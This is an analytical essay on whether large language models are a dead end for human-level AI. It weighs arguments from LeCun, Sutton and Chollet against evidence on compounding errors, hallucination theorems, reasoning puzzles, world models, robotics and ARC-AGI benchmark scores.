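Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) offer another reply in *Beyond Exponential Decay*. They argue that only 5% to 10% of tokens are decisive, so reliability falls more slowly than LeCun's formula implies. They present this as a synthesis of others' findings and have not fitted it to data.

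Evidence from whole tasks is harder to interpret. Toby Ord, in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), found that METR's results roughly fitted a constant risk of failure for each minute the task would take a person. This is LeCun's curve with minutes in place of tokens, and Ord took it as a sign that agents recover poorly from mistakes. He changed his mind in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), after a new analysis seemed to show the risk falling during a task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, then proved that METR's curves can't establish that the risk falls. A mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant risk, gives the same curve as a falling risk, because the hard tasks account for most of the early failures. Comparing repeated runs of the same task could help. When Zhao did this for five leading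 models in METR's older data, the results pointed towards a risk that rises during a task, but they rest on assumptions that can't be checked with that data.

Nobody knows how well agents recover from errors in long tasks. But even if they never recover, there is no fixed ceiling on the length of task they can complete. Without recovery, a model that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and one that gets 99.9% right has an even chance of completing 693. Every tenfold cut in the error rate makes the feasible task ten times longer, and METR's time horizons have grown several-hundredfold since GPT-4.

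### Fixed computation per token

LeCun's other technical objection is that an LLM uses the same amount of computation for each token, whether the question is easy, hard or impossible. This is true, since every token passes through the same number of layers. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025) attributes a broader claim to him, that an LLM uses a fixed amount of computation for every *response*. This is not true of a model that writes a chain of thought, because it can do more computation by writing more tokens.

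A theorem supports the narrower claim. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal (2023) proved that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in a class called TC0, assuming the numbers inside the network have limited precision. One can picture TC0 as circuits of simple voting gates, each of which counts its inputs and switches on if enough of them are on. The circuit may get wider as the input gets longer, but its number of layers stays the same, so it can do a great deal in parallel but can't carry out a sequence of dependent steps that grows with the input.

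One example is working out the final order of five different cups in a row after a long list of swaps. Most computer scientists believe that no TC0 circuit can do this for lists of every length, though nobody has proved it. A person can follow the swaps one by one, and so can a transformer if it writes down the order after each swap. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), Merrill and Sabharwal proved that writing out intermediate steps removes the bound. If the number of steps grows polynomially with the input length, transformers with a slight change to the standard design can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

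These theorems show what a transformer could compute with some setting of its parameters, but not what training will find. In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (2022), David Chiang and Peter Cholak built a transformer by hand that always tells whether a string has an odd number of ones, a task that trained transformers struggle with. The running totals in Sinha and colleagues' experiment are also within TC0, because a circuit can add many numbers in parallel. Yet large models that answered without written steps, including DeepSeek-V3 with 670 billion parameters, couldn't reliably add more than six numbers at once, which is far below any theoretical limit. Similarly, the proof that written steps are enough in principle doesn't show that RL will teach a model to write the right ones.

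### Unavoidable falsehoods

Critics often cite two mathematical papers, which prove very different things, to show that LLMs will always produce falsehoods, or "hallucinate". Ephektikoi (2026), a blogger who wrote with AI assistance, uses both to argue that the errors come from the method itself and that the technology is therefore a dead end.

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli, 2024) treats a model as a computer program that answers every question, and a hallucination as any answer that differs from the truth. The proof lists all the models of some class and all possible questions, then constructs a "truth" that differs from the first model's answer on question 1, from the first two models' answers on question 2, and so on. Every model in the class is then wrong on infinitely many questions.

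The proof works, but it covers any computer program, including the designs LeCun proposes, so it doesn't reveal a limit specific to predicting words. Its "truth" is an artificial function built only to contradict the models, so the theorem gives no error rate for questions that people actually ask. Atsushi Suzuki and colleagues (2025) replied in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* that with enough good data the probability of such errors can be as small as one likes. Under Xu and colleagues' definition, "I don't know" also counts as a hallucination whenever the question has an answer.

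Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum and colleagues prove a result much closer to practice in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). It applies to a model that has only been pretrained and whose probabilities match the statistics of its training text. Such a model makes false statements at a rate at least roughly twice the rate at which it would misjudge whether a given statement is valid. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, where no pattern helps, its error rate is at least roughly the share of facts that appear only once in the training data. If 20% of the birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

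A model can escape this bound by declining to answer. Its output would then no longer match the statistics of its training text, but further training can teach it to do this. The paper argues that laboratories do too little of this training because most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help. It proposes telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With t = 0.9 the penalty is 9 points, and answering raises the expected score only if the model is more than 90% likely to be right.

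OpenAI's own figures show that a model can give far fewer wrong answers, without getting more right, by declining to answer some questions. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, its model o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and only 26% incorrectly, because it declined to answer the other 52%.

A better question in Ephektikoi's essay is whether the remaining error rate is higher or lower than a good professional's, and neither theorem answers it.

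### Longer puzzles and the "Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which many readers took as experimental proof of a ceiling. The team tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on four puzzles that could be made harder step by step: the Towers of Hanoi, a checker-jumping game, a river crossing and a block-stacking task. They also compared some of the models with versions that don't reason at length.

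On easy puzzles the plain models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and at medium difficulty the reasoning models did better. Beyond a certain difficulty, both kinds solved none. As the puzzles approached that point, the reasoning models wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of room to write more. Even when the team supplied the algorithm for the Towers of Hanoi, the models failed at about the same point.

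Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, with Anthropic's Claude Opus as co-author. He later explained that the paper was partly a joke and contained mistakes, but one of its objections invalidated part of the study. The river crossing has no solution with six or more pairs of travellers and a boat that holds three, yet the Apple team had marked models as failing those versions. Lawsen also argued that the longest Hanoi answers didn't fit within the models' output limits. When he asked for a short program that prints the moves, models solved the 15-disk version.

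A replication later in 2025 partly supported both sides. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, by Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, limited its river-crossing tests to solvable puzzles, and models handled cases with more than 100 pairs. On the Towers of Hanoi, however, models still had trouble at around eight disks even when they could give the moves in small batches, so output limits don't fully explain the failures.

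The most convincing explanation, from Sinha and colleagues, is that the models have learned the procedure but make mistakes while carrying it out. This would explain why supplying the algorithm didn't help. It also explains much of why accuracy drops so suddenly, because every extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. A model that gets 99.9% of moves right would solve the 8-disk puzzle 77% of the time, the 10-disk puzzle 36% of the time and the 12-disk puzzle less than 2% of the time. It doesn't explain why the models cut their reasoning short, which looks more like behavior learned in training.

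The point of collapse also varies from model to model. In Sinha and colleagues' test of how many additions a model can do in one go, Claude 4 Sonnet completed 432 and GPT-5 completed 2,176. Meyerson and colleagues' million-step run used the same Hanoi puzzle as the Apple study, with the planning done in advance. The Apple study is good evidence that models from early 2025 were unreliable at long, exact procedures, but it is poor evidence of where the limit lies for later models.

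### Can a student of human text outdo its teachers?

The most intuitive argument for a ceiling is that a model trained to predict what people write will, at best, write what people write. On this view, nothing in its training would lead even a perfect predictor of human text to do something no human author can do.

One objection to a built-in ceiling is that text can be harder to predict than to write. Anyone can multiply two large prime numbers and write down the product followed by the primes. Predicting the primes from the product requires factoring it, which may be beyond any person. Yudkowsky made this point in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). Training rewards a model for skills that the people who wrote its training text lacked, although the model may never acquire them. According to The Decoder, Brown argued in his debate with LeCun that a rule as simple as reducing prediction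 error can produce complex abilities, just as selection for leaving offspring did in evolution.

A predictor can also outperform the people it learned from by averaging out their mistakes. In *Transcendence* (2024), Edwin Zhang, Vincent Zhu and colleagues trained a transformer on chess games between players rated no higher than 1,000. It played at about 1,500 when it chose the moves it predicted were most likely. Weak players blunder in different ways, so the most common move is often better than any one player's choice. But averaging can't correct a mistake that everyone makes, and the same method gave no such gain when trained on games between players rated up to 1,500.

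Reinforcement learning (RL) seems to remove the ceiling altogether, since it rewards success whether or not a person has ever written the answer. Yang Yue, Zhiqi Chen and colleagues (2025) challenged this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared models before and after RL using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. The RL models solved more problems when given one attempt, but the original models solved more when given many attempts, often hundreds.

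Suppose, for example, that the original model solves problem A on 5% of attempts and problem B on 1%. RL raises the rate for A to 60% but lowers the rate for B to zero. The new model does far better on a single attempt, but with 256 attempts the original has a 92% chance of solving B and the new one has none. Yue and colleagues concluded that RL mostly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. They found that training on a stronger model's output did add new solutions.

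Other researchers have questioned the measure, the amount of training and the choice of tasks. Xumeng Wen and colleagues (2025) observed that a model given hundreds of attempts can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. When they also required the reasoning to be correct, the RL models scored higher. (Yue and colleagues had checked some of the reasoning by hand and thought that luck explained little.) Mingjie Liu, Shizhe Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a small model for much longer and on more varied problems. Their paper, *ProRL* (2025), reports that the trained model succeeded on some tasks that the original model failed no matter how many times it tried.

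The cleanest experiment is in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), by Lifan Yuan and colleagues. They invented functions that rearrange strings of letters, so the model's earlier training couldn't have included them, and taught it each one separately. They then used reinforcement learning on problems that combine two functions, and the model learned to combine more than two. This looks like a new skill, though it is built from functions the model had already learned.

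The two camps disagree partly about what it means to say that the original model "could already do it." A random typist would produce any proof given enough attempts, so the claim means little unless the number of attempts is realistic. For a proof that runs to thousands of lines, probably no realistic number of attempts by a pretrained model would be enough. But Yue and colleagues identified a real danger, which is that RL can narrow what a model tries. Most of this research uses small models and short training runs, so it doesn't show how much RL adds at the largest laboratories.

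### Which dead-end claim do these arguments support?

None of them supports the strong claim that the first human-level AI will not be built on an LLM. Even a text predictor with a hard ceiling could be the core of a system that takes a majority vote among several outputs, runs programs and checks its results.

The arguments about compounding errors and fixed computation would have supported the weak claim well in 2022, when models mostly answered immediately. Both are much weaker against the present method, which includes written reasoning and RL. They would regain some strength if agents turned out to recover poorly from errors in long, messy work. They don't support the middle claim, because remedies for both problems already exist.

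Xu and colleagues' theorem applies to every computer program, so it doesn't support any claim that LLMs in particular are a dead end. Kalai and colleagues' theorem supports the weak claim, but only for models trained by pretraining alone. The Apple results modestly support the weak claim, because they suggest that reliability may improve more slowly than reasoning.

The dispute over RL matters most for the weak claim. If Yue and colleagues' finding holds for the largest training runs, present methods will mainly make models more reliable at tasks that pretraining already made possible, and scaling those methods may not be enough. For the middle claim to hold, longer and more varied RL, of the kind NVIDIA and Yuan's team tried, would also have to fail to add the missing abilities.

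## Whether text can replace experience of the world

Two well-known critics think language models fall short because of where their knowledge comes from. LeCun argues that text leaves out most of what children and animals learn about the physical world by watching it and acting in it. Richard Sutton, who shared a Turing Award for helping to found reinforcement learning, argues that a system that learns to predict what people write has no goal and gets no feedback on whether it was right about the world.

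### A four-year-old's eyes and the internet's text

LeCun supports his objection by comparing the amount of data an LLM and a child receive. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024, he put an LLM's training text at about 10 trillion tokens of 2 bytes each, or 20 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry 20 megabytes a second, the child has received more than 1,000 terabytes, about 50 times as much as the LLM.

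Later versions of the comparison use more text and slower nerves. Twenty trillion tokens, the amount NVIDIA used for Nemotron 3 Ultra, come to 60 terabytes at 3 bytes each. Two million nerve fibres at 1 byte a second each carry 2 megabytes a second, so the child receives

16,000 × 3,600 × 2 megabytes ≈ 115 terabytes

The child's lead has shrunk from about fiftyfold to about twofold, mainly because the newer version assumes that the optic nerves carry data at a tenth of the earlier rate, which is more realistic. Kristin Koch and colleagues recorded signals from guinea pig retinas and estimated in *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain* (2006) that a human eye sends about 10 megabits a second, or 2.5 megabytes a second for two eyes. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models (2025) on 36 trillion tokens, or 108 terabytes at 3 bytes each. Some language models have therefore taken in about as many bytes as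 a four-year-old has seen.

Dina reports that LeCun was still making the comparison in July 2026. Equal amounts of data may be enough for his argument, because a child takes in all those bytes in four years and no one could read the text in a thousand lifetimes. But bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. A child who spends an hour in a kitchen receives about 7 gigabytes, nearly all of it about the same kitchen. In *Model Distillation*, Le (2025) records LeCun's reply that this kind of learning needs redundancy. LeCun has a point, since a model can't learn to predict data that has no regularities. But the redundancy still means that 100 terabytes of sight and 100 terabytes of text aren't equivalent amounts of knowledge.

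People born blind receive none of the 115 terabytes, yet they grow up to reason, plan and talk as sighted people do. *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues, 2021) found that blind and sighted people often disagreed about the colour of a particular thing, but gave similar explanations of why things have the colours they do. So language can convey a lot about a sense that someone lacks. This doesn't show that text alone is enough, because blind people also touch, hear and move around.

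LeCun's own research suggests that the child's advantage isn't mainly the amount of visual data. His team's video model, V-JEPA 2, was trained on over a million hours of video, more than 60 times the hours a four-year-old has been awake, and it can't do most of what a four-year-old can. The comparison is a bit unfair, because the model has only about a billion parameters and was trained on short, low-resolution clips. But a child also chooses where to look, picks things up and drops them, and starts with whatever evolution has built in.

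A better version of LeCun's argument is that some knowledge of the world is never written down. In *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, Dawid and LeCun (2023) argue that written sources are unlikely to cover all the experiments that people and animals can carry out in the physical world. Few people, for example, have described how a wet plate feels just before it slips. AI laboratories have begun to fill this gap. Google, for example, trained Gemini from the start on images, audio and video as well as text.

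### Predicting descriptions instead of pixels or words

LeCun's remedy is a world model, which he defined in a lecture as a system that predicts how an imagined action would change the current state of the world (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026).

An obvious way to build a world model is to train a network to draw the next frame of a video. Suppose a ball is equally likely to roll left or right. A network that has to draw a single picture does best on average by drawing a faint ball in both places, which is why such predictions come out blurry. An LLM avoids this problem by giving a probability to every token in its vocabulary, but that method doesn't work for video because nobody can list every possible frame. Newer video generators avoid the blur by drawing one sharp possibility at a time. LeCun still objects that they use capacity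 on details that don't matter. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) gives the example of a driver, who has to predict the movements of other cars but not of the leaves on the trees.

His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. Take a piece of video x and the piece that follows it, y. An encoder E turns each piece into a list of numbers that describes it, and a predictor P tries to get from the first description to the second. Training reduces the error

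‖P(E(x)) − E(y)‖

The encoder can leave out whatever is hard to predict, such as the leaves. In the full design, the predictor also receives an input, z, which represents information missing from x, and different values of z give different possible futures.

The encoder can reduce the error to zero by giving every video the same description, but then the model has learned nothing. Engineers therefore need a second rule that keeps the descriptions informative. One method forces each number in a description to vary from video to video and to be as independent as possible of the others. V-JEPA 2 instead takes its targets from a second encoder that is updated slowly to follow the first.

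LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, describes how an agent would use such a model to act:

1. The encoder turns what the sensors report into a description of the current state, s₀.
2. A module called the actor proposes a sequence of actions, a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on.
3. The world model predicts the result of each action in turn: s_{t+1} = Pred(s_t, a_t).
4. A cost module gives each predicted state a number, which is high for bad states, and adds the numbers up.
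5. The actor changes its proposed actions to lower the total, and the system repeats steps 3 to 5 until it finds a cheap plan.
6. The agent carries out only the first action or two, looks again and starts over.

Engineers have planned this way since the 1950s, calling it model-predictive control. LeCun's system differs by learning its world model and part of its cost module. The rest of the cost module is fixed, and LeCun relies on it to keep the system safe. Because planning is slow, the agent can also train a faster module to imitate its plans, much as a learner driver stops having to think about changing gear.

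For longer plans, LeCun would stack several JEPAs. Meta AI's example is a cook making crêpes. Nobody can predict the path of the cook's hand for more than a moment, but it's easy to predict that the cook will fetch flour, milk and eggs. A higher level would plan in steps like these and give each one to the level below as a goal. In 2022 much of this was still a sketch. Meta said that LeCun had yet to work out, among other things, how to train the learned part of the cost module and how to use short-term memory.

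### What V-JEPA 2 and AMI Labs have shown

V-JEPA 2 is the most complete public test of the idea. Assran and colleagues used its robot version, V-JEPA 2-AC, to control robot arms in two laboratories not in its training data. They gave it a picture of the goal. At each step, the program tried 800 possible movements in the world model, refined them ten times, and chose the one whose predicted result was closest to the description of the goal picture. Choosing each movement took 16 seconds.

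The comparison model was Octo, a small robot controller from 2024 that learned by imitating people. Each figure below is the average of ten attempts in each laboratory.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Move the arm to a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and place it elsewhere | 15% | 80% |
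| Pick up a box and place it elsewhere | 10% | 65% |

The researchers also tested NVIDIA's Cosmos, a world model that generates video. It took 4 minutes per movement and never completed a pick-and-place task. These results are decent evidence for LeCun's claim that predicting descriptions takes less computation and is more useful for control than predicting pixels.

It is much weaker evidence that the design can plan. For the pick-and-place tasks, people supplied two intermediate pictures, one of the robot holding the object and one of the object near its destination. In the timed comparison, the program looked only one movement ahead. The team explains that longer plans are difficult because the number of possible plans grows exponentially and because prediction errors accumulate, which is also LeCun's complaint about LLMs. They also tried several camera positions by hand before finding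 one that worked.

Assran and colleagues also connected the video encoder to a language model. The combined system answered questions about videos better than any other system of its size, scoring 84.0 on PerceptionTest. If physical understanding is what LLMs lack, this result suggests that engineers might be able to add it, which would count against the strong dead-end claim.

When LeCun's company AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, it had no product or research result of its own, according to LeMagIT's *Modèles monde*. The closest thing was VL-JEPA, a model for images and language that LeCun and some of his future employees had published in December 2025. It had 1.6 billion parameters, performed about as well as the best 2-billion-parameter models on visual tasks and needed 2.85 times fewer decoding operations. In September 2026 AMI's head of world models said the company was still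 in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report. LeCun told an audience at Brown University that, at best, researchers might be convinced within five years that they were on a good path to human-level intelligence. His approach will therefore reach that level first only if LLMs stall for quite a long time.

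Other researchers who build world models doubt that LeCun's version is the right one. 蒋 (2026), in *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*, reports that Danijar Hafner, who led Dreamer 4 at Google DeepMind, thinks JEPA may compress the world too much. Dreamer 4 learned to mine diamonds in Minecraft from recordings of people playing and from practice inside its own world model. Randall Balestriero, who has worked with LeCun on JEPA, says the biggest unknown is how to tell whether a model's abstract descriptions contain what a planner needs. The boundary between world models and LLMs is also less clear than the debate suggests. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) describes a transformer-based world model that takes in text, images, video and 3D data and generates what comes next.

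### Goals and feedback

In a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton argued that an LLM learns what a person would say in a situation, not what would happen. Predicting the next token isn't a goal in his sense, because the prediction doesn't change anything outside the model. If something unexpected then happens in the world, the model doesn't learn from it. Training on more video wouldn't answer this objection, because watching video doesn't involve acting.

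In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, an essay from the same year, David Silver and Sutton described the kind of agent they want instead. It would learn over a long stream of experience rather than in short, separate conversations, and it would act through sensors, machines and software as well as text. Its rewards would come from measurable consequences, and it would reason in whatever way worked, even if no person reasons like that. They contrast such rewards with an expert's judgment of an answer before anyone has acted on it, such as a rating of a cake recipe by someone who has not tasted the cake.

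One reply to Sutton is that LLMs no longer learn only by prediction. When a laboratory trains a coding agent with RL, the model's edits have consequences, because the program passes or fails its tests and the reward depends on the result. This gives the model a goal and feedback in much the sense Sutton has in mind, though the environment is a computer and engineers chose the reward. His objection is right about pure text predictors, but the leading laboratories haven't relied on those for some time. Part of the objection still applies, because the feedback covers mostly work a program can check and the model usually stops learning when training ends.

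Sutton also expects systems that learn from experience to overtake those that start from human text. However, Silver and Sutton's main example, Google DeepMind's mathematics system AlphaProof, itself started from human text. Google DeepMind built it on a pretrained language model and trained it on about 100,000 human proofs, and it then generated some 100 million more through trial and error with a proof checker. Without pretraining, a network would practically never write a valid proof or a working program, so it would earn almost no rewards to learn from.

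### Do language models build world models anyway?

LeCun said at Brown University that almost none of today's agents can predict the outcome of their actions. Researchers have tested versions of this claim since 2022, starting with games and maps.

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They gave it no board or rules, but it learned to predict legal moves almost perfectly. They then trained a second, simple network to read the state of each square from the first network's internal activity, and it was right about 98% of the time. To check that the model used this internal board, they altered the activity to represent a different position. The model's predicted moves changed to fit the new position, even when no real game could have reached it.

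Keyon Vafa and colleagues reported a more worrying result in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). They trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for New York taxi trips. The models nearly always gave valid next turns, but they often treated two routes ending at the same junction differently, even though both should allow the same onward turns. When the researchers reconstructed the map implied by the models' answers, it contained streets that don't exist. Many of the models' routes also failed when the researchers forced detours.

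The type of training data explains part of the difference. Li's team used random legal games, which included many absurd positions. The efficient routes used to train some of the taxi models rarely included a wrong turn, and the models trained on random wandering handled detours much better. A model can predict ordinary cases very well without a coherent map, so high accuracy on them isn't good evidence that it has one.

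Vafa and colleagues returned to the question in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) with a transformer that accurately predicted the paths of planets. When they adapted it to predict the forces on those planets, its answers implied a meaningless law of gravity that varied from one sample to another. The model seemed to have learned rules of thumb for orbits rather than Newtonian mechanics. But it was a small model trained only on orbital data. A large LLM's training text also includes Newton's laws, although that doesn't guarantee the LLM applies them.

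Actual LLMs also did badly in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning* (2025), by Archana Warrier and colleagues. The researchers let 517 people and three leading models explore simple grid worlds with unknown rules, then asked them to predict hidden events, make plans and notice when the rules had changed. People did better than the models, and extra computation helped the models in only some of the worlds. Newer models have since replaced all three, so the result is a poor guide to current models.

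*From Word to World* (2025), by Yixia Li and colleagues, offers more favourable evidence. They trained LLMs to predict what happens next in text-based environments. The models could keep track of the environment's state over many steps, and agents did better when they used these predictions to check an action before taking it. That is close to the planning LeCun describes, with words in place of abstract descriptions. How much the predictions helped depended on how varied the training data were and how complex the environment was.

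There is also a theoretical argument. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Jonathan Richens and colleagues proved that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must contain a predictive model of its environment. Their proof shows how to extract the model from the agent's choices. Suppose a lever opens a door 70% of the time, and the agent must choose between making the door open at most k times in its next 100 pulls and making it open more than k times. A competent agent switches from one goal to the other when k is near 70, which reveals its estimate of how often the lever opens the door.

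The theorem assumes that the agent can see the complete state of a fairly simple environment, and the accuracy of the model it guarantees depends on how competent the agent is. Still, it makes LeCun's claim hard to defend for software, because an agent that reliably completes long programming tasks must be able to predict a good deal about what its commands will do. The theorem doesn't show whether the same agent can predict physical events, such as what happens in a kitchen.

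### Driving and household robots

LeCun's favourite practical evidence is that teenagers learn to drive in 20 hours. He used it in 2022 and, as ITHome reports, in Seoul in October 2026, then repeated it after the Riemann proof. In the post that NDTV quotes, he added that companies have billions of hours of driving data and that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without training.

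One user who answered him pointed out that the 17-year-old has had 17 years of training. LeCun would agree, since his theory is that people learn to drive quickly because they already have a world model. The 20 hours should therefore be compared with what a *pretrained* system needs to learn a new task, not with all the data it has ever been trained on. V-JEPA 2-AC needed less than 62 hours of robot video. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that its Gemini Robotics On-Device model, which descends from a language model, could learn some new tasks from 50 to 100 demonstrations. These tasks were far simpler than driving, so people are still ahead, but the gap is much smaller than the one between 20 hours and billions of hours.

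LeCun is right that Level 5 cars don't exist. Level 5 means a car can drive itself wherever and whenever a person could. Driverless taxis are at Level 4, which means they can drive themselves only in particular areas and conditions. Within those limits they have gone from a curiosity to a normal service. Dawid and LeCun could mention only restricted services in parts of San Francisco, Phoenix and Beijing. In February 2026 Waymo said it was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. In an earlier peer-reviewed paper, Waymo's own researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same places and found about 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries.

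Driverless taxis mainly show that a machine can drive more safely than people without learning the way people do. They don't show that LLMs can drive, because they rely on laser sensors, detailed maps and networks built for driving. Waymo has used Gemini to help its cars interpret rare events, though, and in 2024 it published EMMA, a research model that turns camera images into a planned route written as text.

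Household robots are a more direct test, because several of the leading controllers have a language model at their core. Google DeepMind's RT-2 (2023) is a model trained on web images and text, then taught to output robot movements as tokens. It succeeded in 62% of tests with unfamiliar objects and settings, compared with 32% for an earlier controller without the web training. In 2025 Physical Intelligence built a controller, π0.5, on a small vision-and-language model from Google. Robots using it tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes they had never been in, though they often made mistakes. Later that year the company let a successor practise on real robots and learn from its errors and from human corrections. The robots then got more than twice as much done in the same time on some of the hardest tasks, such as making espresso.

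Knowledge from web text and images carries over to physical work, and practice adds to it, as Sutton would predict. The results still fall far short of what an eight-year-old can do in an unfamiliar kitchen. But that gap is a problem for every current approach, including LeCun's own, which needed intermediate pictures to move a cup across a table. His robot tests also compared his approach with Octo, not with a controller built on a large language model, so they don't show which approach is ahead.

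Human-level AI may not need physical skills, either. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition excludes physical tasks, and most of what people call cognitive work doesn't involve them. The driving argument supports calling LLMs a dead end for that work only if a system without physical understanding would also fail at programming, law or research. LLMs have made a lot of progress in programming and mathematics without that understanding. They still do badly at choosing research questions and judging arguments, and a lack of common sense might be part of the reason, but no experiment has traced those failures to a lack of physical experience.

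## Whether a system that stops learning after training can be general

In LeCun's example, a teenager learns to drive in 20 hours and retains the skill. A language model's weights normally stay fixed once training ends, so anything it works out during a conversation is lost unless somebody saves it. François Chollet, who created the Keras programming library and co-founded the ARC Prize, thinks intelligence is the ability to learn new things quickly, and he doubted that language models could do much of that. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes worry more that the models don't retain what they learn.

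### Skill and the speed of acquiring it

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argued that skill at a task says little about intelligence, because a developer can buy skill with practice or built-in knowledge. Suppose two programs reach the same chess rating, one after 100 games and the other after 100 million. They are equally skilled, but on Chollet's account the first is far more intelligent, provided its programmers didn't build in a lot of chess. In simplified form, his definition averages this ratio over many tasks:

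generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

The numerator measures how much of the solution did not come from the system's practice. Priors are what the system knew at the start, and experience is what it took in while learning.

Chollet designed the puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1 to test this. Each one shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and a single rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The rule might be to keep only the largest shape, or to extend a line until it hits a wall. The test taker has to work out the rule and gets two attempts to draw the exact answer for a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so remembering old answers helps little. The puzzles assume only what small children know, such as that objects can be counted, so that people and machines start with roughly equal prior knowledge.

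### What happened to Chollet's prediction

In 2024 Chollet argued that language models mostly retrieve patterns stored during training, and that making them larger would not help them with unfamiliar problems. He preferred to combine deep learning with program synthesis, in which software searches for a program that fits the examples, according to the forum post *François Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*. He also said that year that OpenAI had set back progress to AGI by five to ten years, a remark repeated in Afifi-Sabet's *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (2026). Scores on the ARC puzzles supported his view at the time. GPT-3 had solved none of them in 2020, and GPT-4o solved about 5% in 2024. Two people who tried the private set scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

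In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1, at an estimated $4,500 per puzzle. A year later GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% for less than $12 per puzzle. Chollet accepted that o3 was a breakthrough and suggested that it might be searching through chains of thought much as a synthesis system searches through programs. OpenAI researchers described o3 as a language model trained with RL. In a January 2025 post (quoted by the programmer Simon Willison), Chollet wrote that passing ARC-AGI-1 shows "non-zero fluid intelligence" but is little indication of how close a system is to human intelligence. By the end of 2025 he had narrowed his complaint to large-scale *pretraining*, which he said had plateaued on true generalization (Chollet 2025, *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*).

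ARC Prize released a harder set of grid puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. Each task had been solved by at least two members of the public, though the average tester solved only about 60%. Leading models at first scored in the low single digits. By the summer of 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored over 90% on both the earlier set and the new one at negligible cost, according to Alberto in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*.

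ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of 135 small video games without instructions. The player has to explore, find out what the goal is and plan how to reach it. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring. On each level a model earns

(human actions / model actions)²

up to a maximum of 1, so a model that needs twice as many actions as the human reference earns 25%. At launch, the reference was the second-best of ten first-time players. One critic, whom eWeek's *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* cites, argued that ARC Prize had designed the method to produce low scores, and every leading model did score below 1%.

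"Humans solve 100%" means that each game was solved by at least one person, not that a typical person solves them all efficiently. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official gameplay logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in a low figure, but it is plausible because the scoring uses a demanding reference player and a squared penalty.

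### One model, two scores

The best score rose to 7.8% with GPT-5.6 Sol, 30.2% with Claude Opus 5 and 62.7% with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Astra also scored 99.9% on the same games. The difference came from the harness, the program that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. ARC Prize's Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. Its Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests, and condenses the conversation when it gets too long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores and the total cost of each run, which the table rounds to the nearest thousand dollars:

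| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's own launch coverage made the same comparison.

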